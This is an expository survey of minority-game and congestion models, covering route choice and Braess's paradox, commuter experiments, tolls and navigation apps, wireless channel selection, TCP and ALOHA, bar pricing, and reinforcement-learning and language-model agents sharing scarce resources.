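Drivers correspond to traders, routes to buying and selling, and short travel times to profits. Like the traders, each driver in *Effects of Network Structure on the Performance of a Modeled Traffic Network* (2017) has several strategy tables, which prescribe a route for every recent history of congestion on a freeway. Manuca and colleagues also name road traffic as an example of minority dynamics, but warn that a model of any particular system may need other ingredients.

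The minority payoff suits roads better than markets in one respect, because a driver's travel time depends on what other drivers choose for the same trip, while a trader's profit depends on later prices. Drivers also need to get somewhere, so they have a reason to take part even when the crowd slows them down. But real routes are seldom interchangeable, and a road slows gradually as it fills rather than becoming a losing choice once more than half the drivers use it.

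Finite capital is harder to translate to traffic, because the limited capacity belongs to the road rather than the driver. The nearest equivalent of an agent's limited cash is a driver's budget of time or toll money. A driver who has spent the week's toll money has to take the free road, much as an agent without cash has to sell before buying again. The cap on holdings becomes trivial, since a driver can take only one car on one route at a time.

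Road traffic has no equivalent of wealth that grows with success. A driver who saves ten minutes a day for a year still takes up the space of one car. Drivers who choose badly take up the same space, so they keep their influence on traffic, unlike losing speculators in models where capital evolves. The traffic models below also leave out budgets, so they are closest to the basic game with unlimited resources.

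### Two roads and 18 drivers

Suppose 18 people drive between the same two places every day. The trip takes 6 + 2n minutes on the main road and 12 + 3n minutes on the side road, where n is the number of drivers on that road. This is a congestion game, because the travel time on each road depends only on how many drivers use it.

If 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road, every trip takes 30 minutes. A driver who moved to the side road would need 33 minutes, and one who moved to the main road would need 32. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

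The equilibrium total of 540 minutes is slightly above the lowest possible total. With 11 drivers on the main road and 7 on the side road, the trips take 28 and 33 minutes, and the total is 539 minutes. But a side-road driver could then cut the trip to 30 minutes by switching, which would restore the equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the total travel time in equilibrium (the worst one, if there are several) divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is only 1.002.

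Other road layouts can make it much higher. Suppose the 18 drivers have two routes, each with a narrow stretch that takes 2 minutes for each driver on it and a wide stretch that always takes 40. With nine drivers on each route, every trip takes 58 minutes. The city then builds a shortcut that takes no time and lets drivers use both narrow stretches and neither wide one. Even with all 18 drivers on it, a narrow stretch takes 36 minutes, which is less than the 40 on a wide one, so everybody uses the shortcut and every trip takes 72 minutes.

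A new road can make everyone's trip longer, an effect known as Braess's paradox after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968. Total travel time would be lowest if only two drivers took the shortcut. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of total travel time when drivers each choose their own fastest route to the lowest possible total, is about 1.25.

In the two-road example, selfish choices cost almost nothing once drivers reach the equilibrium. The bigger danger is that they never reach it. Drivers who switch one at a time always do, and the proof uses the quantity

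Φ = Σ (6 + 2k) + Σ (12 + 3k)

where k runs from 1 to the number of drivers on the main road in the first sum, and from 1 to the number on the side road in the second. When one driver switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as that driver's travel time. Every switch that saves time lowers Φ, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the drivers, so the switching must stop. It stops when nobody can gain by another switch.

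The proof fails when many drivers switch at once. The table assumes that every driver hears yesterday's travel times and takes the road that was faster. For an empty road, it lists the time the drive would take without traffic.

| Day | Drivers on main road | Drivers on side road | Main road (minutes) | Side road (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 28 | 33 | 29.9 |
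| 2 | 18 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 42 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 6 | 66 | 66 |
| 4 | 18 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 42 |

The oscillation starts from the best possible total and continues forever, with an average trip of 54 minutes. If just a third of the drivers had reacted to the report after day 2, six would have moved to the side road and the roads would have been in equilibrium on day 3. Even random choices would work fairly well. If each driver independently took the main road with a probability of 68%, the average trip would take about 31 minutes.

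### Adaptive drivers in a city

*Adaptive drivers in a model of urban traffic*, by De Martino, Marsili and Mulet, examines when drivers who learn do better than drivers who choose at random. The model city is a square grid with 200 streets. Each driver travels daily between two points by one of two routes, each 50 streets long. Every day, the score of each route falls in proportion to the traffic on its streets, and the driver takes the route with the better score. Drivers know the traffic on both routes, as they might from a traffic bulletin.

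As in the minority game, H is zero when all streets are equally busy in the long run, while σ² also includes day-to-day changes in traffic. If the driving time on a street is proportional to its traffic, a higher σ² means longer trips overall.

In De Martino and colleagues' model, adaptive drivers found the quieter streets when traffic was light and did better than random drivers. Traffic became more even as the number of drivers grew, until at about three drivers per street no route was better than another on average. Beyond this point, drivers kept switching routes, the fluctuations in traffic rose steeply, and random drivers did better than adaptive ones.

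In a simplified version where routes are random collections of streets, the exact threshold is 2.96 drivers per street. This equals 1/0.3374 and matches the critical point of the minority game with two strategies per agent, with streets in place of information states. "Heavy traffic" here means many drivers per street rather than gridlock, because streets in the model have no fixed capacity and each extra car adds the same delay however full the street is.

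De Martino and colleagues then added random errors to the drivers' information about the route they hadn't taken. In a city with about five drivers per street, moderate errors reduced the fluctuations to below the level produced by random choice. In longer simulations, smaller errors were enough, which suggests that even tiny ones would eventually work. But the errors have to differ from driver to driver, because drivers who all received the same wrong report would still react together.

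Drivers who consistently overrated the other route behaved much as before. When drivers consistently overestimated the traffic on the other route by the amount each would add by switching, each settled on one route and the fluctuations disappeared. This bias corrects the error that minority-game agents make when they ignore their own impact.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues used the travel times of the two-road example in an experiment. In each of 12 sessions, 18 people each chose a road 200 times and earned more for shorter trips. Most were law or economics students in Bonn. In six sessions, participants learned only their own travel time after each round. In the other six, they also learned the time on the other road.

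On average, 5.98 people took the side road with limited feedback and 6.06 with full feedback, almost exactly the equilibrium number of six. But the number kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 under limited feedback and 1.7 under full feedback. These fluctuations made the average trip 0.9 minutes longer than in equilibrium under limited feedback and 0.8 minutes longer under full feedback, so full feedback helped only slightly.

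People who switched roads more often earned less. With limited feedback, some may have switched to check the other road. But the link between switching and low earnings was stronger with full feedback, when nobody needed to check.

The sessions never came close to the oscillation in the table, probably because people reacted differently to the same experience. Selten and colleagues classified 44% of participants as direct responders, who tended to change roads after a slow trip. Another 14% were contrary responders, who tended to change after a fast trip because they expected others to crowd onto the same road. After a jam on the main road, direct responders leave it while contrary responders on the side road move onto it, so their moves partly cancel out.

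A simple learning model with both kinds of response reproduced the averages and fluctuations. However, only one of the 12,100 combinations of starting values that Selten and colleagues tried matched all six measures, which weakens the support for the model.

The fluctuations were slightly smaller than independent random choices would produce, which is a standard deviation of about 2. De Martino and colleagues' model predicts larger fluctuations than random choice when traffic is heavy, as it was here with nine drivers per road. The model's threshold for heavy traffic applies to large networks, so the experiment isn't a strict test. Still, differences between people may have reduced the fluctuations, as independent errors did in the model.

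Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, also found that 12 groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split when everyone received the same reports, while groups of language-model agents often did not. Experience may also matter, because in an experiment by Noussair and Qiao (2026), in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everyone congestion information led to worse outcomes at first than giving it to nobody, but better outcomes in the long run.

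### Tolls and recommendations

A controller can change what drivers pay. In the two-road example, a main-road toll worth 5 minutes gives the lowest total travel time. Each of the 11 main-road drivers spends 28 minutes and pays the equivalent of 5 more, which equals the 33 minutes on the side road, so nobody gains by switching. This leaves all 18 drivers three minutes worse off than before the toll, but if the operator divides the revenue equally among them, each ends up about three seconds better off than before.

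The general rule is to charge drivers for the delay they cause others, which economists call marginal-cost pricing. In *A Route Choice Experiment with an Efficient Toll*, Hartman (2009) let people choose between a short road that could become congested and a longer one that couldn't. The toll derived from theory brought road use very close to the optimum.

A controller can also change what drivers know. Lu (2025) compared this with a tax in *Persuade or Price?*. Groups of five people chose between a shared resource, which lost value as more people used it, and an alternative that was sometimes good and sometimes poor. Participants didn't know which it was, but in one version a planner who did know sent each person a private recommendation.

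Overall, participants gained from the tax and lost from the recommendations, even though they followed about 75% of the recommendations. When the alternative was poor, the best number of users was two. Recommendations raised the average from 1.7 to 2.5, which Lu attributes to some people ignoring advice to stay away because they expected others to follow it. The tax lowered the average from 2 to 1.4, which also misses the target, but Lu argues that the fairer comparison is with one user, the best number when people can't tell whether the alternative is good.

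Navigation apps face a similar difficulty. In 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, and clogged the town, according to *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024). Better-designed information might prevent this. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2026) identifies a type of information, based on traffic density, that leads to a single stable equilibrium and keeps traffic flowing freely. The evidence is a mathematical proof and a numerical example, not a trial with drivers.

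### Fixing some drivers' choices

A third option is to fix the routes of some drivers and let the rest choose their own. *Controlling collective dynamics in complex, minority-game resource-allocation systems* (2013) reports that fixing the choices of a few agents can eliminate herding, in which most agents crowd onto a few resources. Zhang, Huang and colleagues extended the method in *Controlling herding in minority game systems* (2015) to cases where the fixed agents are unevenly divided between two resources.

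In the basic model, agents see only the last choices of their neighbours in a network. If 70% of an agent's neighbours chose road A, the agent chooses road B with 70% probability. The controller fixes the agents with the most neighbours first. In simulations of 1,001 agents in networks where a few agents have very many neighbours, the variance was lowest when about 40% of agents were fixed and rose again when more were fixed.

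An example with 100 drivers shows why there can be too many fixed drivers. Suppose 25 drivers are fixed and all of them take road A. According to the theory of Zhang and colleagues, in a densely connected network of this kind they make up half of each free driver's neighbours. The free drivers see so many cars on road A that only 25 of the 75 choose it, which puts 50 drivers on each road.

With only 10 fixed drivers, the free drivers overreact, and about 47 cars end up on road A. With 40 fixed drivers, the extra ones have fewer neighbours and so less influence, and about 56 cars end up on road A. The best share of fixed drivers in this theoretical case is a quarter, which is lower than in the simulations, where agents had fewer neighbours.

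Controlling even a quarter of all drivers would be difficult. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed agents may need compensation because they give up the chance to take the better road. The model also assumes that drivers copy or avoid their neighbours, but most real drivers now see the same traffic map.

### Navigation apps and learning vehicles

Google has tested a milder form of control in real traffic. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large American cities. In each city, Google chose about 100 road segments that were often congested. On some days, Google Maps steered trips away from these segments, but only if another route took about as long. On other days it worked as usual.

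The change altered the recommended route for less than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments, which saves 12 seconds on a ten-minute stretch. Across all affected roads, including those that received the extra traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%. The gains are small, but they were measured in real cities, and the comparison of whole days includes effects on drivers who don't use the app. The experiment supports the idea that a controller can reduce congestion by redirecting a small share of drivers, with little inconvenience to them.

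Autonomous vehicles could choose routes with less coordination, each learning from its own trips. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers choosing between two roads. When all of them took the shorter road, the average trip lasted 53 seconds. A single learning vehicle soon learned to take that road.

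Problems began when several vehicles learned at once, because each was trying to adapt to others that were also changing. With ten learning vehicles, five of the seven algorithms never settled, and average trips took 67 to 72 seconds. The other two took a very long time to settle, in some cases thousands of simulated days. Some algorithms had problems with only four learning vehicles. When the human drivers could adapt too, even the two successful algorithms produced average trips of 70 seconds or more.

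This example isn't a minority game, because the drivers had to learn to join the majority. The longer road has priority over the shorter one, so there are two equilibria, and in both of them all 22 drivers take the same road. The experiment shows that simultaneous learning can be unstable even when drivers need to make the same choice.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt. In the simulation, autonomous vehicles that learned and tried only to shorten their own trips replaced 40% of 1,035 human drivers. The vehicles' trips became 3.7% shorter, while the remaining human drivers' trips became 1.7% longer.

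The researchers then added a penalty for the delay that each vehicle caused to others, which works like a marginal-cost toll. With a small weight on this penalty, human drivers' trips were only 1.1% longer than before, and the vehicles did as well as when they were selfish. The average saving for all traffic rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, but this difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

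A larger weight made traffic as a whole slower again. This is surprising because, with a weight of 1, each vehicle's travel time plus its penalty equals the time it adds to all traffic. The likely reason is that vehicles have difficulty learning from a signal that also depends on what hundreds of others are doing.

The penalty also takes a lot of computation, because it requires an extra simulation for each vehicle, with that vehicle removed. Psarou and colleagues therefore applied it only to the 10% of learning vehicles whose choices affected traffic most. Those vehicles' trips became 0.2% longer, while the selfish vehicles' trips became 4.2% shorter. When the 10% were chosen at random, their own trips still became 3.5% shorter, but human drivers benefited less. The vehicles whose cooperation helps others most therefore stand to lose the most by cooperating, and their owners would have little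 reason to do so without compensation.

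## What do the models say about communication networks?

Communication networks, like roads, slow down when too many users choose the same route or channel. But engineers can decide how each device reacts to congestion, which nobody can do with drivers or traders. Schemes based on the minority game can spread devices more evenly than random choice with very little signalling. The studies below don't show that these schemes work better than the simpler rules engineers already use.

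### Routers that serve two classes of traffic

Yeung and Wong designed their model with cash mainly for financial markets. In *Temporal Effects of Agent Aggregation in the Dynamics of Multiagent Systems*, they suggest that it could also describe routers, the devices that forward data through a network, when these try to treat several classes of traffic fairly. The paper doesn't simulate a network or explain how the parts of the model would correspond to one, but for two classes the translation could be:

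| Market | Network |
|---|---|
| Buying | Sending voice data |
| Selling | Sending file data |
| Cash | Share of recent rounds spent on file data, with older rounds counting less |
| Tendency to balance buying and selling | Fairness between the classes |
| Being in the minority | Sending the class that fewer other routers are sending |

With a memory factor of 0.4, the latest round makes up 60% of a router's record and the round before it 24%. A router that has just sent file data therefore usually sends voice data next. If the routers share a link that reserves half its capacity for each type of data, two nearly equal groups will keep both halves busy if they alternate so that one sends file data while the other sends voice data.

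This works only if the routers act in step, always have both kinds of data waiting and need equal capacity for each. Even then, a network designer could get the same result more directly by making every router alternate and setting half of them to start with voice, so the adaptive strategies are useful only if nobody can set the routers this way.

### Choosing an access point

Wireless devices often have to choose a channel without knowing what others will do. Michalopoulou, Petrova and colleagues (2016), in *Employing Minority Games in self-organizing wireless networks*, argue that minority games suit this problem because the devices need to exchange little information. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2007), in *The Simplex Game*, analyse a scheme for choosing among several Wi-Fi access points, which could also work for radio channels. Each access point divides its capacity equally among its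 users, so devices do best where there are few others. The scheme works as follows:

1. Before the start, each device draws a few strategies at random. A strategy is a table that names an access point for each of P possible signals.
2. In each round, the network broadcasts one of these signals to every device. It can describe recent performance or simply be a random number.
3. The device picks one of its strategies and connects to the access point that the strategy names. The probability of picking a strategy is proportional to e^(Γ × score), where a larger Γ makes the device favour high scores more strongly.
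4. The device updates the scores of all its strategies. A strategy gains points if its access point has fewer users than average and loses points if it has more. When scoring an unused strategy, the device adds itself to the users of the access point it would have joined.

Suppose 100 devices share five access points, so the average is 20 users each. One device follows a strategy that selects access point A, which gets 23 users. Its other strategy would have selected C, which gets 18. The first strategy loses points in proportion to 3, the number of users above the average. The second gains points in proportion to 1, because C would have had 19 users if the device had joined.

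That last adjustment corrects the main error of agents in the ordinary minority game, which is ignoring their own impact. As a result, the devices settle into a Nash equilibrium.

The devices don't need to send messages to one another or to a controller. They do need the loads of the access points they didn't use, but the network could broadcast the loads as five numbers per round, however many devices there are. A central controller would have to track all 100 devices and send each one an instruction.

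For two strategies per device and B access points, Mertikopoulos and Moustakas derive an approximate formula for the variance relative to random choice:

(1 − √[1/(π(B − 1)α)])²

Here α is the information ratio P/N. The formula applies when α is above 1/(π(B − 1)); below that value, the predicted variance is zero. The table applies the formula to 100 devices, five access points and 25 signals.

| Method | Typical deviation from 20 users per access point |
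|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.0 |
| Broadcast signal and learning | 1.7 |
| Central assignment | 0 |

Simulations with five access points matched the formula closely, and the devices settled within about P rounds. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas write that the scheme's efficiency "rivals that of centrally controlled systems", but they didn't simulate such a system. A controller with information about every device could assign 20 devices to each access point.

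They also found that adding access points can make the number of users at each one fluctuate more. With 100 devices and 64 signals, the fluctuations are largest with four or five access points and shrink as more are added. But a deviation of two users matters more when the average is 7 than when it is 50. The typical deviation in their formula keeps growing as a share of the average load, from 3% with two access points to 13% with five and 29% with fourteen.

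*Correlated Anarchy in Overlapping Wireless Networks* (2008), also by Mertikopoulos and Moustakas, extends the scheme to access points with different capacities. If three of them provide 50%, 30% and 20% of the total capacity, the fairest division of 100 devices is 50, 30 and 20, which gives every device the same speed. The price of anarchy doesn't depend on how unequal the capacities are.

### Coordinating with one bit

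A network can also coordinate devices with much less information. Ranadheera, Maghsudi and Hossain (2016), in *Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control*, simulated 31 devices, each with a computing task that it could do itself in 20 milliseconds or send to a nearby base station. The station worked on all the tasks at once and finished them in one millisecond per task received, so sending was faster only if fewer than 20 devices did it.

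After each round, the station broadcast a single bit indicating whether fewer than 20 devices had sent a task. The devices used ordinary minority-game strategies and didn't know the limit. Even so, the number sending tasks stayed close to 20 and fluctuated least when the devices remembered three rounds.

A device won if it sent its task when the station was uncrowded, or kept it when the station was crowded. An average of 14.7 of the 31 devices would win if they all decided by coin toss, and 19 would win if exactly 19 sent their tasks every time. The minority game's result was between the two. Ranadheera and colleagues acknowledge that the devices could not reach an equilibrium because they ignored their own impact.

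Sending fewer signals can also shift the load to the devices. According to the survey *Resource Management and Quality of Service Provisioning in 5G Cellular Networks* (2020), game-based methods use a lot of energy and computing power in each device.

### More than two channels

When there are many channels, choosing among them at random wastes a lot of capacity. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* describes the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, in which N people choose among N restaurants that can each serve one customer. In the paper's version, nobody eats at a restaurant if two or more people turn up, much as two devices that transmit on the same channel can ruin each other's signals. If people choose at random, only about 37% of them eat, but learning can raise this to between 50% and 80%.

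Information about free channels can worsen crowding if too many devices act on it. In *Emergence of grouping in multi-resource minority game dynamics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2012) simulated 10,000 agents choosing among five resources, each with room for 2,000. In every round, an agent looked at its neighbours with probability p and copied one who had just used an uncrowded resource. Otherwise it chose at random.

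At p = 0.45, the resources split into a group of two and a group of three that took turns being crowded. Huang and colleagues' simplified theory gives these numbers of users:

| Round | Each resource in the group of two | Each resource in the group of three | Agents at uncrowded resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 3,350 | 1,100 | 3,300 |
| Even | 1,100 | 2,600 | 2,200 |

In odd rounds, the group of three has room, so all the agents who follow their neighbours go there in the next round. That fills the group of three and empties the group of two, and the cycle repeats. If everyone chose at random, each resource would usually have between about 1,960 and 2,040 users, and nearly half the agents would be at uncrowded resources.

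The 16 resources could be grouped in many ways. As p increased, an equal split into two groups of eight became stable first, followed by increasingly unequal splits, up to a group of four and a group of twelve.

Alternation makes the swings larger here because the agents who respond to their neighbours all move in the same direction. In Yeung and Wong's model with cash, alternation steadies the total because the two groups of agents are always on opposite sides.

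### When each device can reach only two places

Most devices can reach only a few of a network's access points. The parallel minority game represents this by giving each agent two fixed options out of many locations. Suppose six devices share three access points, X, Y and Z. The three devices at X can also reach Y, the two at Y can also reach Z, and the one at Z can also reach Y.

Access points X, Y and Z have loads of 3, 2 and 1, but no device can gain by moving alone. A device that moved from X to Y would still share with two others, and one that moved from Y to Z would still share with one. If one device moved from X to Y while another moved from Y to Z, every access point would have two. Longer rows can be much more uneven. Nine access points with loads from 9 down to 1 would also be stable if each device could reach only the next one in the row.

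Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, simulated 101 locations with an average of 21 to 151 agents each. An agent considered moving only if its location had more agents than some reference number, and the probability of moving was half the excess as a share of the location's population. They tried three reference numbers:

| Reference number | Result |
|---|---|
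| Average population of all locations | Settled quickly at a relatively high variance |
| Current population of the agent's other location | Settled quickly at a lower variance |
| Population of the other location when the agent was last there | Settled slowly, with the lowest variance in larger populations |

Outdated information worked best because agents remembered different moments. When a location emptied, the agents who could move there noticed at different times, so they didn't all rush in.

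The same delay eventually stopped all movement. An agent updates its memory of a location only by going there. If it is at a location with 60 others and remembers 70 at its other location, it stays, even if the other location now has only 40. Some agents therefore stayed permanently in the more crowded of their two locations.

Tyagi, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Spin Glass Mapping of the Parallel Minority Game*, show that spreading the agents evenly is equivalent to finding the lowest energy of a spin glass, a magnetic material in which atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. If s is +1 when an agent chooses one of its locations and −1 when it chooses the other, the sum of squared deviations from the average population is

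E = Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i + constant

J_ij depends on which locations agents i and j share, and h_i depends on how popular agent i's two locations are. Tyagi and colleagues describe the frozen states as local minima of E, in which no agent can do better by moving alone. This description fits the six-device example but not every frozen state in the simulations, since some agents stay put only because their information is out of date.

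They also argue that the mapping explains why the problem is hard to solve, since finding the lowest energy of a spin glass is generally very hard. But this particular problem is easy for a computer that knows every agent's two options. The computer can look for a chain of possible moves from one location to another with at least two fewer agents, move one agent along each link, and repeat until no such chains are left. Standard network-flow methods do this efficiently. The problem is hard for the agents because they have to act separately on limited information.

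Zhu and Meng (2026), in *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs*, consider agents who belong to several overlapping groups and must make the same choice in all of them. A transmitter that can interfere with several sets of neighbours is in a similar position. If each group has k members and each agent belongs to d groups, their approximate theory puts the critical information ratio at

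2d(k − 1)/k²

For groups of five and three groups per agent, the formula gives 0.96. With 1,000 agents, there would be 600 groups and 960 information states. For predictability to vanish in every group, the agents' choices would have to satisfy 576,000 conditions, one for each group in each information state, which is far too many for 1,000 agents. Unlike the critical point in the ordinary game, the formula therefore can't mark the point where all patterns disappear. Zhu and Meng call for numerical tests of how the model behaves near the transition.

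### Rules that engineers can impose

Much of the internet already uses a simpler method of sharing capacity, which doesn't require senders to predict what others will do. In the classic form of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), each sender gradually raises its rate until it detects lost data, which it treats as a sign of congestion, and then halves its rate.

Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 12, and their rates have reached 3 and 10. The link is overloaded, so both halve their rates, to 1.5 and 5. Each then adds 1 per round, and after three rounds they overload the link again at 4.5 and 8. They halve their rates again, to 2.25 and 4. The gap between them has shrunk from 7 to 1.75, because halving both rates also halves the gap, while equal increases leave it unchanged.

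This works only if senders follow the rule. A sender that never slowed down would take capacity from those that did. Engineers can largely prevent this by building the rule into the software, which few users would think of changing.

Mertikopoulos and Moustakas give another example of a common rule, the ALOHA protocol, in which identical devices share a channel by transmitting at random. If ten devices are waiting and each transmits with 10% probability, exactly one transmits in about 39% of time slots. Taking turns would fill every slot, but the devices would have to agree on an order. A single rule also suits some devices better than others, since a phone call can't wait for a quiet moment the way a file download can.

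Engineers can also design rules for choosing channels. Leith and Clifford developed one for neighbouring wireless networks that requires only feedback about interference on the current channel. They proved that it always finds an arrangement without interference if one exists. Engineers can set a device's objective too. *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Botelho and colleagues, 2025) includes fairness in the reward from which each transmitter learns.

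Regulators can settle some conflicts in advance. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) describes an American radio band in which military radars have first priority, followed by companies that bought temporary rights at auction, and then the public.

Financial regulators can halt trading or limit positions, but they can't assign half the traders to buy and half to sell, because traders own their money, can change their software, and gain by acting differently from others. Even if traders obeyed such assignments, prices would no longer reflect their judgements about what an asset is worth, which is a large part of a market's purpose.

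### When the owner sets prices

The owner of a shared resource may have its own interests. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* treats the bar as a player that adjusts its prices as it learns how customers respond. The bar needs enough income to stay open, and customers see how crowded it is only on nights when they attend. The paper suggests applying the same approach to network operators that charge more during congestion.

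If the bar and its customers both learn, they could create a new cycle. A large discount fills the bar, and customers who dislike the crowd stay away the next week. The bar then offers another discount to win them back. The paper describes this possibility but doesn't simulate it or prove when prices and attendance would settle.

It also warns that the bar might charge too much and keep attendance below the level that is best for everyone combined. This doesn't follow if all customers are alike, as the model assumes. Suppose an evening is worth 10 − K/10 to each of the K people who attend, and serving them costs nothing. If entry is free, 100 people come and the crowd makes the evening worthless. At a price of 5, 50 people come, which gives the highest total value, 250. That price also earns the bar the most.

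The bar keeps all of that gain because its customers pay exactly what the evening is worth to them. If some customers valued the evening more than others, the most profitable price could keep out too many people.

Prices can steer wireless devices in the same way. In *Correlated Anarchy in Overlapping Wireless Networks*, charging for data lowers an access point's effective capacity for users. If two access points are equally fast and a charge halves the effective capacity of one, 30 of 90 devices would use that one and 60 would use the other. *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026) examines the possibility that companies sharing the same frequencies learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

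An owner could also hide attendance figures, an option the El Farol study lists but doesn't analyse. Simulations by Vemula and Biswas suggest this could sometimes reduce crowding, since agents spread out best when their information was old. But an owner that earns money from every visitor might prefer to hide the figures on the most crowded nights, when customers need them most.

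## What happens when AI systems are the competitors?

The agents in most of the models so far follow rules that a modeller wrote. Researchers have begun to replace these agents with two kinds of AI system. Reinforcement learners find out by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Language models take a description of the game as input and output a choice.

Reinforcement learners can share a scarce resource almost perfectly if their settings are right. Language-model agents have mostly done no better than coin tossers, and sometimes much worse. One reason is that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice.

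The experiments with minority games and the El Farol bar track only the agents' scores, as the original minority game does. Agents start with finite capital only in the trading experiments.

### Learning by trial and error

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, simulated 101 agents and a bar with room for half of them. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every possible attendance in the last round. Each row has an estimated value for going and another for staying at home. After each round, the agent adjusts the estimate for the action it took, moving it part of the way towards

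reward + weight on the future × expected value of the next situation

The reward is 1 for being in the minority and 0 otherwise. The main simulations discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round, so a reward ten rounds away counted about a third as much as an immediate one.

A setting called the temperature determines how often agents explore, which means trying the action that looks worse. If an agent values going 0.1 more than staying, it goes almost always at a temperature of 0.01, 73% of the time at 0.1, and 52% of the time at 1.

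| Temperature | What happens | Variance of attendance per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Attendance usually gets stuck in a repeating cycle | about 0.25, as with coin tosses |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | Attendance is always 50 or 51 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | Attendance swings more than with coin tosses | above 0.25 |
| 5 or more | Agents choose almost at random | about 0.25 |

With almost no exploration, one early win can fix an agent's choice for a given attendance, and the population falls into a cycle that may be far from an even split. A little exploration breaks these cycles. The population then settles into the best possible arrangement, in which 50 agents always go, 50 always stay at home and one switches at random. The switching agent loses every round because whichever side it joins becomes the majority. Its choice decides which group of 50 wins, so everyone else wins about half the time.

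With more exploration, some agents still keep a preference for a long time while others choose almost at random. The committed agents are rarely split evenly, and their imbalance adds to the random variation. The result can therefore be worse than coin tossing, even without the shared strategy tables that cause crowding in the ordinary game.

At a temperature of 0.1, agents coordinated best when they updated their estimates slowly and weighted future rewards heavily. Agents that learned fast and gave future rewards little weight did worse than agents that chose by coin toss. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents need to value both past experience and long-term rewards.

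Part of this effect may have a simpler cause, which is that far-sighted agents explore less at the same temperature. An agent that wins half its rounds values its habit at about 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 when the weight is 0.9, but at only 0.5 when the weight is zero. Larger values tend to widen the gap between the values of the two actions, which makes the agent less likely to try the lower-valued one.

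Volatility also depends on what the agents can observe. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, explain that attendance kept fluctuating widely in some early attempts because each agent knew only its own last action. They also describe learners that adjust the probability of each action directly, without estimating its value. These learners keep volatility low without settling into fixed roles. Their individual choices look nearly random but offset one another slightly, so coordination doesn't seem to require any agent to lose permanently.

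### Mixing two ways of learning

In *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, Zhang and colleagues combined Q-learners with agents that choose between two fixed strategy tables, as in the original minority game. The 301 agents had a memory of three rounds, which puts the original game deep in its crowded phase. The Q-learners chose at random in 1% of rounds.

Populations made up only of Q-learners had lower volatility than populations of agents choosing at random. Adding agents with strategy tables reduced volatility further until they made up about 73% of the population. Above that share, volatility jumped. Near the threshold, runs with the same settings could end with either low or high volatility.

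The improvement came from Q-learners who offset the swings of the agents using strategy tables. When few agents used tables, most Q-learners split into two equal groups that always chose opposite sides. As the number of table users grew, more Q-learners joined a third group, which chose whichever side had won several times in a row. Zhang and colleagues compare this to momentum trading, or trend following. By moving to the side that others had neglected, the third group prevented either side from winning for long stretches.

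The momentum followers earned less than the other Q-learners, although everyone benefited from the steadier attendance. Above the 73% threshold, there were too few momentum followers to offset the table users' swings.

### What is the best model worth if everyone has it?

Language-model agents raise a different problem, because many competitors may use the same model. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies how much a stronger model gains in the minority game as more agents adopt it. The paper calls the stronger model the frontier model and the weaker one the secondary model.

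The theory starts with a pattern in the secondary agents' choices. If these agents lean towards buying after a certain history, each buys with probability 1/2 + e, where e measures how exploitable the group is. Each frontier agent sells with probability q, the model's reliability, and otherwise buys.

The average secondary agent then adds (1/2 + e) − (1/2 − e) = 2e to excess demand. The average frontier agent subtracts q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If frontier agents are a share f of the population, the expected excess demand per agent is

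A/N = 2e(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

While this is positive, buyers are in the majority and the frontier agents, who mostly sell, have the advantage. It reaches zero at a share of

2e/(2e + 2q − 1)

For e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In a population of 100, the 75 secondary agents create an average surplus of 15 buy orders, which the 25 frontier agents cancel with an average surplus of 15 sell orders. The secondary agents are like the producers in earlier models, whose patterns disappear once enough speculators exploit them. The threshold is lower for a more reliable model, because fewer copies can cancel the pattern.

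Beyond the threshold, the outcome depends on how frontier agents respond to each other. If they herd, they all keep following the same rule and become the new majority. If they share the winning side, just enough of them sell to keep sellers in the minority, and the rest buy. The table shows the frontier agents' average payoff minus the secondary agents' in a very large population, with e = 0.1, q = 0.8, and payoffs of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

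| Frontier share | Herding | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 50% | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| 75% | −0.8 | +0.27 |

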